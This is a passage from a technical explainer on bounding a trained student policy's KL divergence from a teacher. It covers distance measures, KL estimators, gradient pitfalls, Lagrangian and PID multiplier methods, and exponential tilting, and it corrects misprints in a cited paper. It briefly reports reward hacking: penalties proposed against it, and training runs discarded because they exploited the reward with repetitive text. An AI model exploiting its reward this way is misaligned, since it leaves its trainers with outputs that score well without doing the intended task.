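By contrast, the percentile clipping that Nazari and colleagues use is meant to cap the largest per-step divergences at a chosen percentile, so that a few complete disagreements are penalized no more than moderate ones. (The printed formula takes the larger of the divergence and the percentile value, but a cap needs the smaller.) Clipping suits a reviewer who wants a short list of changes, but not an operator who mainly fears a single disastrous action.

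Averages and maxima can also be combined. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) studies language-model agents trained on samples from slightly outdated versions of themselves. It takes the largest divergence at each position in the text and averages these maxima over positions. It also argues for accepting or rejecting whole trajectories, because if training ignores a single token, the tokens after it still follow the same text, including what the outdated version wrote.

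### Other distances

Three other measures are common. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\frac12\sum_a|\pi_S(a)-\pi_T(a)|$, and runs from 0 to 1. The Hellinger distance, $\sqrt{1-\sum_a\sqrt{\pi_S(a)\pi_T(a)}}$, has the same range. The chi-squared distance of the student from the teacher, $\sum_a\frac{(\pi_S(a)-\pi_T(a))^2}{\pi_T(a)}$, has no upper limit. The table compares them for the grade-4 student from the start of this discussion and for two students that always take an action the teacher rarely takes.

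| Distance | 50/50 student, 90/10 teacher | Always takes a 1% action | Always takes a one-in-a-million action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.51 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Forward KL | 0.37 | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.99 | nearly 1 |
| Hellinger | 0.32 | 0.95 | nearly 1 |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | 99 | 999,999 |

Total variation penalises the amount of probability that moves, wherever it goes, so moving one percentage point onto an action the teacher never takes incurs the same penalty as moving it onto a common one. Operators can interpret it as the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event. If the total variation between trajectories is 0.1, switching policies cannot raise the probability of a breakdown, delay or accident by more than ten percentage points. A small KL gives a similar guarantee, because total variation is never more than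 $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A trajectory KL of 0.02 nats keeps every such change within ten points. At 4.6 nats the bound is 1.5, which gives no guarantee because total variation can never exceed 1.

Hellinger distance is more sensitive to small probabilities, but it stays finite even when the student gives zero probability to an action the teacher is certain to take. Nazari and colleagues tried it for that reason, but it didn't help in their grids.

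Chi-squared distance penalises the student far more heavily than KL does for taking actions the teacher rarely takes. It equals the variance of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, over actions sampled from the teacher. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) explains that this ratio causes trouble because it cannot fall below zero but can grow without limit, so a few tokens that the old policy rarely produced can dominate an estimate. Limiting chi-squared distance from the old policy therefore also keeps its data useful for evaluating the new one. Researchers have proposed chi-squared penalties against reward hacking for related reasons.

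KL still has one practical advantage over all three because it adds up along a run. The sum of the per-step total variations is only an upper limit on the total variation for the whole run. Chi-squared distances compound, so if every step has a distance of 0.1 whatever the state, a run of 100 steps has a distance of about 13,800.

### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can add up the divergence over all of them. Developers estimate it from text the student has written, and many look only at the token it actually chose. Let $r$ be the teacher's probability of that token divided by the student's. Three common estimates, which John Schulman popularised, are $k_1=-\ln r$, $k_2=\frac12(\ln r)^2$ and $k_3=r-1-\ln r$. In the grade-4 example they work out as follows:

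| Estimate | Student repairs | Student replaces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true reverse KL, but k2 does not. A single k1 estimate can be negative, although the divergence never is. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) shows that k1 also becomes noisy where student and teacher disagree strongly. The k3 estimate is steadier there, but it can become extremely large when the student samples text to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the student does.

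*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) measured how far GPT-2 had moved after training to write positive film reviews. Using 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, it estimated the KL divergence at 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, the k1 estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16, while the k3 estimator had one of 2.54 and averaged only 6.28 because of numerical errors. The per-step method, which computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. It adds little computation because the model calculates those probabilities anyway.

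Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that the per-step method never has a higher variance than k1. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. A surprising token at one step can lead to text where the two models' predictions differ less than usual. In k1, the high contribution from the token and the low contribution from the later text cancel, but the per-step method averages away only the high one. Still, the per-step method had lower variance than k1 in every configuration tested, and the reduction was largest when the two models were close.

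### The gradient is a separate problem

Training needs the gradient of the distance as well as a good estimate of it. The gradient is how the distance changes when the student's parameters change, and Tang and Munos showed that several popular programs compute it incorrectly. The student's parameters affect the distance both by determining which tokens the student samples and by appearing inside the logarithm in its formula. Software that simply differentiates the estimate accounts for only the second effect.

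For k1, the remaining gradient averages to $\sum_a\pi_S(a)\nabla\ln\pi_S(a)=\sum_a\nabla\pi_S(a)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty therefore adds noise without pulling the student towards the teacher. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL for a single choice, which pulls the student towards the teacher but makes it settle on a different policy from the intended one. Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient, even though k2 gives the wrong value for the divergence. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports similar problems with k1 and k3 in models that write by filling in text over several passes. With k1, the measured divergence fell far below zero as the policy drifted, and with k3, the gradient spiked.

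k1 can be used correctly by subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number instead of differentiating it. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both placements for k1 and k3 by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, the only option whose gradient is correct on average. It was often unstable with k1 in the differentiated loss, and it collapsed partly or completely at every penalty weight with k3 in the reward. The popular choice, k3 in the loss, was stable but did worse than k1 in the reward. At one penalty weight, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss for the Qwen model by 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, which were outside the training subject. For the Llama model, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%), so the results don't show that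 a correct gradient helps more on unfamiliar tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether a token's penalty should account for the tokens that come after it. The correct gradient penalizes each token for the divergence of everything that follows, since an early choice can lead into text where the two models differ. Tang and Munos consider a penalty that leaves this out a partial gradient at best. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, prefer to leave it out in reasoning tasks, where the texts are long and the rewards reliable. Their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%, but it also replaced the fixed teacher with a moving average of the student, so the gain doesn't show whether leaving out later tokens helped. Noise from later tokens grows with length, and the answers in Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs had at most 1,024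 tokens, so they and Zhang and Ba could both be right about their own cases. The full gradient is the appropriate one for an operator who has promised to limit the divergence of whole runs.

Storing the whole vocabulary's probabilities at every position also takes a lot of memory. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares three records that take less: a few extra tokens sampled at each position, the most likely tokens with their probabilities, or nothing beyond the chosen token. Sampling extra tokens takes little compute because the model doesn't have to continue the text from them. But a method that squares the estimate needs separate samples for the estimate and its derivative, or the gradient becomes biased again. Zhang and Ba compute the exact KL on the most likely tokens and add one sampled token to represent the rest, which keeps both the value and the gradient correct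 on average.

Computing the KL on only some of the tokens can make the student much worse. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one on the small model's own text. With a forward KL computed only on the teacher's most likely tokens, the small model's average score on three mathematics tests fell from 41.3% to 1.4%, which they attribute to the bias from the missing tokens. With k1, the score rose to 46.8%. The k1 signal took extreme values where the teacher gave the student's token almost no probability, and capping or discarding those values raised the score by about another point. Removing them makes sense for imitation, but in corrective training they mark the moments when the student does something the teacher almost never would. An operator who removes them from the gradient should still log them and have someone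 review them.

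## How does the student solve the constrained problem?

Training improves a policy in small steps, and nothing in an ordinary step keeps the student within a limit on distance. The usual solution is to charge the student for its distance from the teacher, at a price high enough that going beyond δ doesn't pay. Let V(θ) be the expected cost of a run when the student's network has parameters θ, and D(θ) its distance from the teacher. The task is to minimise V while keeping D at or below δ, and the version with a price is the Lagrangian:

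$$L(\theta,\lambda)=V(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(D(\theta)-\delta\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on D − δ in L, in units of loss per nat. Training adjusts θ to decrease L and λ to increase it. When the student exceeds the bound, D − δ is positive, so λ rises. When the student is inside the bound, D − δ is negative, so λ falls, but never below zero.

### A price for deviation

Suppose a machine reaches grade 4, and the student decides once whether the technician should repair it until a repair works, which costs 0.67 on average, or replace it for 6. The teacher repairs 10% of the time, and δ is 0.51 nats of reverse KL. At each price, a different student minimises L:

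| Price λ | Share repaired | Distance D | Cost V | Lagrangian L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 2.04 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 2.43 | 50% | 0.51 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.09 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

With a Lagrange multiplier of 1, the student goes far beyond the bound, and with 5 it leaves most of the allowed divergence unused. At 2.43 it lands on the bound. This value also gives the operator's savings from loosening the bound, which would be about 0.024 per broken machine if δ rose by 0.01 nats. Nazari and colleagues also found that looser bounds led to lower final multipliers in their grids.

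The pair of policy and price that solves the problem, (θ\*, λ\*), is a saddle point:

$$L(\theta^*,\lambda)\le L(\theta^*,\lambda^*)\le L(\theta,\lambda^*)$$

for every λ ≥ 0 and every θ near θ\*. The right-hand inequality means that at the price λ\* no nearby policy has a lower cost once the penalty is included. The left-hand one means that no other price would make L larger. It also ensures that the student respects the bound, because if D were above δ, a higher price would always make L larger.

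It follows that λ\*(D(θ\*) − δ) = 0, which is called complementary slackness. Either D(θ\*) equals the bound δ or the multiplier λ\* is zero. In the example, a student that always repairs is 2.3 nats from the teacher. If the operator sets δ to 3, the bound doesn't restrict the student, so λ\* is zero.

### The algorithm step by step

Nazari and colleagues search for the saddle point with an algorithm they call primal-dual policy gradient. The student can start as a copy of the teacher.

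1. Run the student's current policy N times. For each run τ, record the cost C(τ) and the log-ratio ln(P_S(τ)/P_T(τ)), which compares the run's probabilities under the student and the teacher.
2. Change θ slightly in the direction that lowers L.
3. Add a small multiple of (average log-ratio − δ) to λ, keeping λ between 0 and a cap.
4. Repeat until θ and λ settle. If λ has settled at the cap, double the cap and continue.

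The second step needs the gradient of L. Written as a sum over all possible runs, the Lagrangian is

$$L=\sum_\tau P_S(\tau)\left[C(\tau)+\lambda\ln\frac{P_S(\tau)}{P_T(\tau)}\right]-\lambda\delta.$$

The parameters θ appear twice, in the probability of each run and inside the logarithm. Applying the product rule and the identity ∇P = P ∇ln P gives

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_S}\left[\nabla_\theta\ln P_S(\tau)\left(C(\tau)+\lambda\ln\frac{P_S(\tau)}{P_T(\tau)}+\lambda\right)\right].$$

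Since θ doesn't affect how machines wear, ∇ln P_S(τ) is the sum of ∇ln π_S(a_t | s_t) over the decisions in the run. The algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled runs without a model of the wear. Each update makes the decisions in high-cost runs less likely, where the cost includes λ times the log-ratio. The +λ at the end comes from differentiating the logarithm. Because it is the same for every run, its contribution averages to zero and only adds some noise.

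With a penalty weight of 2.43, the 50/50 student's log-ratio of 1.61 for repairing adds 3.9 to the cost of 0.67, and its log-ratio of −0.59 for replacing subtracts 1.4 from the cost of 6. Both options total about 4.6, so the student gains nothing by shifting probability either way. The constrained optimum is so often random because the penalty on repairs grows as the student repairs more often, until their totals are equal.

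λ is capped because the convergence proof requires it to stay in a finite range. Doubling the cap eventually makes this range large enough, provided some finite λ can enforce the constraint. If δ = 0, no finite λ is enough, because the student would still gain from deviating slightly from the teacher. In that case, the operator can simply keep the teacher.

### What the convergence theorem covers

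Nazari and colleagues prove that θ and λ converge to a saddle point with probability 1, and that θ\* is then a local optimum of the constrained problem. For the reverse KL, they assume that the student never takes an action to which the teacher gives zero probability. Adding noise to the teacher can ensure this. They also assume that the student's action probabilities change smoothly with θ, and that training starts close enough to the local optimum.

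The remaining assumption concerns the step sizes in round k, $\alpha_1(k)$ for θ and $\alpha_2(k)$ for λ. Each sequence must sum to infinity, so that the parameters can move as far as they need to, and its squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The ratio $\alpha_2/\alpha_1$ must also shrink to zero. For example, $\alpha_1(k) = k^{-0.6}$ and $\alpha_2(k) = 1/k$ meet these conditions. The shrinking ratio makes λ change slowly enough for the policy to settle at each value of λ, so the proof can treat λ as constant when analyzing θ.

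A local optimum is the best policy only among nearby ones, so two starting points can lead to students with different costs. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence and allows the student to break the bound during training. It is unclear whether the experiments met the theorem's conditions. The policy was trained using Adam with a constant step size of 0.001, and the paper describes λ's learning rate as decaying from 0.001 to 0.001, which must be a misprint.

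The paper's Corollary 1 goes further and is partly wrong. It states that if θ\* lies in the interior of the allowed parameters, the gradient of the cost itself vanishes there, so ∇V(θ\*) = 0. The proof argues that when λ\* is positive, D equals δ, and "hence" ∇D = 0. But the value of a function at one point doesn't determine its slope there. When the bound binds, the correct condition is

$$\nabla V(\theta^*)+\lambda^*\nabla D(\theta^*)=0.$$

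In the example, raising the probability of repair lowers the cost at a rate of 5.33 and raises the distance at a rate of 2.20. Neither slope is zero, but they cancel when the distance is weighted by a Lagrange multiplier of 2.43. If the corollary were right, a binding bound would leave the student at a point where small changes to its policy barely affected the cost, so loosening the bound slightly would hardly help. The main theorem doesn't depend on this mistake, and neither does the corollary's other claim, that training reaches a stationary point of the Lagrangian.

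### Changes that make it practical

The basic algorithm is too noisy to train well, so Nazari and colleagues add a critic, a second network that predicts the remaining cost from each state. They judge decisions by the difference between the actual and predicted costs. This way, the algorithm doesn't penalize the decisions in a run that was expensive only because the machine started in poor condition.

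The penalty uses the per-step KL instead of the log-ratio of the whole run, which varies more. The program then differentiates the penalty directly. This gives only part of the gradient, because it ignores how the student influences which states it visits.

To discourage random policies, the researchers add a second constraint, which holds the student's average entropy at a small value. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and their target of 0.02 nats corresponds, with two actions, to choosing one of them 99.7% of the time. The constraint has its own multiplier, ζ, which can be negative. If the student becomes too certain too early, a negative ζ rewards randomness and so keeps it exploring. (The printed update for ζ changes λ instead, another misprint.)

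The entropy constraint can conflict with the bound. If grade 4 were the only decision, a nearly deterministic student would have to repair almost always, which breaks a bound of 0.51 nats, or replace almost always, which costs about 6. The teacher's cost is 5.5, so the best permitted student would be worse than the teacher. It could not copy the teacher, whose policy is too random to satisfy the entropy constraint. An operator who needs a predictable policy should therefore check that at least one nearly deterministic policy satisfies the bound and beats the teacher.

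Percentile clipping instead lets the student disagree freely in some states. At each time step, the program finds the ρ-th percentile of the per-step divergences across the sampled runs and lowers anything above it to that value:

$$\mathrm{CLIP}_\rho(D)=\min\{\rho\text{-th percentile},\,D\}.$$

Suppose that in 15 of 100 runs the student disagrees with the teacher by 5 nats at some step, and in the rest it copies the teacher exactly. With ρ = 80, the 80th percentile is zero, so the 15 disagreements incur no penalty. If there are 25 such runs, the percentile is 5 nats and each disagreement incurs the full penalty. In this second case, the max that the paper prints by mistake would give a penalty of 5 nats in all 100 runs, including the 75 in which the student copied the teacher. The paper also describes ρ as the percentage of visited states in which the student may disagree, but ρ = 100 means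 no clipping, so the percentage exempt from the penalty is 100 − ρ.

Clipping weakens the operator's guarantee, because δ limits only the clipped average and the true divergence can be far larger. The student also uses the divergence that clipping leaves uncounted wherever disagreeing with the teacher raises the reward most, which may be where a mistake would do the most harm.

Another option is to relax the penalty where the teacher has little preference between actions. Nazari and colleagues tried a teacher that chose among four moves at random in many states. A student that always picks the same move in one of those states is 1.4 nats from the teacher in reverse KL, even though the teacher has no preference to preserve. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes multiplying the penalty at each token by a measure of the old model's certainty. This weighted penalty worked better than the ordinary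 one when language models learned to add numbers. It doesn't help when the old model is confidently wrong, which is often the case when an operator wants to correct a manual.

### Is there always a price that works?

Every policy within δ has a penalty of zero or less, so for any Lagrange multiplier, the lowest value of L is a lower bound on the cost of the best student within δ. This is why no value in the table's last column exceeds 3.3. If the highest of these bounds is below the lowest cost achievable within δ, the difference is a duality gap, and no multiplier will make the student settle on the constrained optimum.

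If the student in the example may not act at random, a duality gap appears. Always repairing exceeds the limit on distance from the teacher, so the best permitted student always replaces, at a cost of 6, but the highest lower bound is only about 5.0. The student always repairs when the Lagrange multiplier is below 2.43 and always replaces when it is above, so adjusting the multiplier would keep switching the student between the two policies.

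*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that allowing random policies removes the gap for a broad class of problems. Each constraint must limit an expected total of some bounded reward, such as the number of breakdowns, and at least one policy must satisfy every constraint by some margin. If one policy suits a strict limit and another suits a loose one, some policy visits states and takes actions at exactly the average of their rates, so its costs and breakdowns are also the averages of theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limits, which closes the gap. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers.

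The theorem doesn't cover a KL bound, because the per-step penalty depends on the student's own probabilities and so isn't a fixed reward. Paternain and colleagues write that it wouldn't be surprising if the result could be adapted, and it can be for the reverse KL summed over a run. Mixing two students in the same way averages their costs, and because this divergence is a convex function of the visit rates, the mixture's divergence is at most the average of theirs. The teacher satisfies the bound strictly whenever δ is positive. The argument doesn't carry over directly to the forward KL that Nazari and colleagues mostly used, and clipping destroys the convexity that the argument relies on.

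Neural networks can't represent every policy, so they may leave a small gap. If a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, the gap is at most ε times the largest possible total return, plus a similar term that grows with λ. Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each value of λ. It shrank more slowly, and only to near zero, when they took a single gradient step for each value, as practical programs do.

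### Fixed, adjusted or enforced

The simplest method is to choose the penalty weight λ once and keep it fixed. With no duality gap, every δ has a λ that gives the same trade-off, so in principle the operator can specify either number, but in practice the right λ is hard to guess. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were best with a penalty weight of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with a weight of 0 or 2. The right λ also depends on the units of cost. If the plant's accountants switch from thousands of dollars to dollars, λ must grow a thousandfold, while δ stays the same.

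When the constraint is linear, even the correct multiplier can fail to lead the student to the constrained solution. Suppose the operator limits repairs to half of all broken machines instead of limiting the KL. The multiplier is then 5.33 per repair, which exactly cancels the saving, so every share of repairs gives the same L and the student may settle on any of them. A KL penalty avoids this in the example because it is a curved function of the share of repairs.

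Ziegler and colleagues found that language models trained with the same penalty weight β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original. This is why they adjusted β in some runs, using the following rule:

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{target}}{\mathrm{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, note that β then behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, since it rises when the distance exceeds the target and falls otherwise. But the limit is soft, because β changes by at most 2% per update, whether the student is 20% or 200% over the target, and needs at least 35 updates to double. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and still had to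 discard runs that ended with a KL above 20, because they tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

An adjusted multiplier also tends to oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes this to λ being a running total of past violations. λ grows as long as the student is over the limit, so it peaks just as the student returns to the limit. The penalty is then too strong and pushes the student well inside the limit. λ falls until the student crosses the limit again, by which time it is too low. The oscillations in λ and the violation are a quarter of a cycle apart, which engineers recognise as a sign of a badly tuned integral controller.

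Training can oscillate like a weight on a spring, with the curvature of the Lagrangian, ∇²V + λ∇²D, acting as friction. When the curvature is small, the oscillations last longer. Changing the multiplier λ slowly also prevents them. In the one-decision example, with exact gradients, they start only when λ's learning rate is about five times the policy's. But if λ changes slowly, the student can exceed the limit for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

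Stooke and colleagues instead make the price respond to more than the running total:

$$\lambda=K_P(D-\delta)+K_I\sum(D-\delta)+K_D\,\Delta D,$$

with negative values set to zero. The first term reacts to the current violation, which adds friction, and the last reacts to how fast the distance is changing (ΔD). This is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), which is common in industry. It damped the oscillations and gave the best results to date on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards. Those constraints limited hazards rather than distance from a teacher, but the multiplier works in the same way.

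The running total of violations can still grow too fast when the limit is tight and the student starts far outside it. The students in Nazari and colleagues' experiments, for example, began as networks trained without any bound. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a weighted average in which older violations count less and less. But a penalty weight based on this average falls to zero once the violations stop, so a student that needs a penalty to stay within the limit will settle slightly outside it. An operator could allow for this by setting δ a little lower.

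In simulation, temporary violations do no damage, but an oscillating training run may end with a bad policy. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that standard methods guarantee convergence only for the average over all rounds, while the operator usually deploys the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for language models with "optimistic" updates, which use earlier gradients to predict the next one.

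The strictest option is projection, which moves the student back to an allowed policy after every update. Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) nearly satisfies its constraints in every round this way, but each projection requires a slow search. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison on Safety Gym in which simple multiplier methods did as well or better.

A reverse KL bound on whole runs allows an easier correction after training. If the student ends at 0.6 nats and δ is 0.5, the operator can choose randomly before each run, using the student with probability 5/6 and the teacher otherwise. The mixture's divergence is at most 0.5 nats, and it keeps five sixths of the student's gain. However, staff may find it odd to work under two procedures.

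### Making closeness the goal

Moskovitz and colleagues reverse the roles of reward and closeness, training the student to stay as close as possible to the original model while its rewards reach chosen levels. An operator who knows the required saving but not the right δ could use the same approach. Requiring a cost of 3.3 with the least possible deviation gives the same 50/50 student as before.

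Their experiments trained GPT-2 to continue conversations, with one reward for resembling a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They set a target for each reward at the point where increasing it further began to lower a separate evaluation score. Holding both rewards at their targets gave better scores than ordinary training with hand-tuned weights, and targets 10% higher or lower did worse. All the scores came from automatic measures of text, so the results don't show that people would prefer the replies.

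The researchers also kept each multiplier within a fixed range and used little momentum in its updates, since otherwise it stayed high too long after the student met a target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a reimplementation that replaced the smooth function bounding the multipliers with simple clipping, because the function caused the same delay.

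The problem is easier to solve when a formula gives the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, as it does when the student chooses among a few fixed answers, because only the multiplier then has to be found. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies this to pairs of answers, raising a learned safety score while requiring a minimum helpfulness score. The original policy fell short of the minimum by 0.24. The trained policy fell short by 0.0006, with no shortfall on test data, and its safety score was higher. These figures rely on the same kind of learned scores that training optimised, so they show that the multiplier enforced the constraint but not that the answers were safer.

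### A frozen robot policy

*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) uses a multiplier to correct a robot's movements without changing the teacher's network. The teacher turns a vector of random noise into a short sequence of movements. A small second network adds an adjustment to the noise before it enters the teacher, and the constraint keeps the average squared length of the adjustment below δ.

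Half the squared length of the nudge approximates the KL divergence between the nudged noise and the original, so their usual δ of 0.35 corresponds to about 0.18 nats per decision. The same fixed network turns both kinds of noise into movements, so the movements can't diverge by more than the noise does. But the approximation fails if the nudge cancels the noise. The robot would then always make the same movement in a given state, so the KL divergence would be infinite while the squared length stayed finite.

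In a test with four equally good goals, the student still reached several of them with δ at 0.01 or 0.05 but settled on one at 0.1. Small allowances at each decision add up over a run. Always choosing the same one of four equally likely goals requires a total divergence from the teacher of ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, and δ = 0.1 allows that much within 28 decisions.

On a physical robot arm, the corrected policy succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts to pick up and place a cube, compared with 18 of 40 for the teacher. It hung a mug in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 of 20 for the teacher, but this difference could be due to chance. These trials didn't include a student trained without the bound, so they don't show whether the bound helped. The evidence that it helped comes from a simulated task with a robotic hand and a pen, where removing the multiplier made training unstable, lowered the success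 rate and steadily narrowed the range of movements the robot used.

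## How much reward can the student gain within the bound?

For a single decision with a reverse-KL penalty, a short formula gives the best student at each value of the multiplier λ. All the repair shares in the earlier table come from this formula. The objective behind it is older than its use in language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

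### The best student at a given price

Suppose the student chooses once among several actions, and action $a$ earns the reward $r(a)$. Training maximises the expected reward minus λ times the reverse KL from the teacher. The best student multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by $e^{r(a)/\lambda}$, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_T(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_T(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}.$$

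This is exponential tilting. To see why no other student does better, take logarithms, which gives $r(a)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_T(a)}+\lambda\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward shows that, for any student,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}[r(a)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every student. The second is never positive and is zero only when the student equals $\pi^*$. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* calls this solution classical and builds its training method on it.

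An operator usually sets δ rather than λ. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, prove that the two are interchangeable here. They call the bound a trust region, although it is centred on a fixed teacher. As λ falls, the tilted student's KL rises steadily from zero, because its rate of change with respect to $1/\lambda$ is the reward's variance divided by λ. The KL approaches $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the teacher's total probability of the best actions. Each δ between zero and $-\ln p$ therefore matches exactly one λ, and the tilted student at that λ is the unique optimum. When δ reaches $-\ln p$, the bound allows the student to take the best actions exclusively, so loosening it further does not increase the reward.

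The theorem assumes that the teacher gives every action some probability and that the rewards are not all equal. It covers one decision at a time. Saadi and Wang use it only to motivate a method for training small language models to imitate larger ones, because computing the tilted policy would require scoring a huge number of tokens at every position. Their benchmark results therefore don't test the theorem. One of their measurements is relevant to how much a student could improve on its teacher. At 28.8% of positions, a separate scoring model rated the next token proposed by a 1.5-billion-parameter model at least as good as the one proposed by its 7-billion-parameter teacher.

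### An example with three actions

Suppose the teacher takes three actions with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and these actions earn rewards of 1, 2 and 4. The teacher's average reward is 1.30. The table shows the best student for several penalties per unit of distance from the teacher. The last column is the reward gained since the row above, divided by the extra distance.

| λ | Action probabilities | Expected reward | Reverse KL (nats) | Extra reward per extra nat |
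|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.30 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.63, 0.19, 0.18 | 1.72 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.36, 0.18, 0.45 | 2.55 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.91 | 3.79 | 2.49 | 0.7 |
| 0 (limit) | 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.4 |

The student reaches the full possible gain at a distance of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, from the teacher, because the teacher takes the best action one time in 20. It reaches half of that gain at about 0.86 nats, less than a third of the distance.

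In every problem of this kind, λ, the extra reward per nat, falls as the bound loosens, so the first small deviations are the most valuable. For a small δ, the gain is about $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\delta}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward under the teacher, here 0.51. With a bound of 0.01 nats, the student can already gain about 0.11. A cautious operator can set a tight bound and still get a worthwhile share of the improvement, provided the teacher sometimes takes the better actions.

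### Actions the teacher never takes

If the teacher gives an action zero probability, multiplying by $e^{r(a)/\lambda}$ leaves it at zero, however large the reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this for tasks that an answer either solves or fails. If the teacher never solves a task, no student at a finite reverse KL can solve it, and the best student is the teacher itself. The teacher is also the best student if it always solves the task, since there is nothing to gain.

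The student may be permitted to take an action that the teacher gives a tiny probability, but may not find it in practice. Always taking a one-in-a-million action adds only 13.8 nats of distance from the teacher, but a student that starts as a copy of the teacher needs about a million tries to find it once. The distance grows with the logarithm of the action's rarity, while the number of tries grows in proportion to the rarity. Similarly, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that trains a language model on outcome rewards may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the model it starts from. If the engineers already know of a good action that the manual leaves out, they would do better to write it into the teacher than to hope that training finds it.

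*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that a forward-KL bound would allow such actions at a finite penalty. In the three-action example, though, a forward-KL bound with any finite δ would rule out always taking the third action.

### Choices that lead to further choices

In most tasks, an action also affects which choices come later. Exponential tilting still works if the student scores each action by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The value of a state is λ ln Z, the best achievable reward from that state on after subtracting the penalty. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) sets out this version of tilting.

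Suppose the three-action choice comes second and λ is 1. Reaching it is then worth 1.79 (an expected reward of 2.55 minus 0.75 for deviating from the teacher, with rounding). Suppose the first decision also offers a safe alternative worth 1.5. A student that scored the two options by what the teacher would earn afterwards would prefer the alternative, because the teacher averages only 1.30 on the three-action choice. This would be a mistake, because the student will choose better than the teacher there. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* notes that tilting each token by the teacher's expected results generally gives a different policy from tilting whole responses.

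The identity that proved the formula also carries over. A suboptimal student's reward, minus the penalty, falls short of the optimum by λ times the student's KL from the optimal student, summed over the run. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same quantity as a single KL between whole trajectories. In the example, the teacher's score of 1.30 is 0.49 short of the optimal 1.79. Always taking the third action falls 0.79 short, because the penalty for 3.0 nats of deviation exceeds the extra reward.

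### A limit on gains and losses

The tilted student is the best one, but an operator may also want to know what any student within the bound could do, including a badly trained one. Suppose the return of every possible run lies in a range of width $R$, and take the KL over whole trajectories. Then

$$|J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)|\le R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

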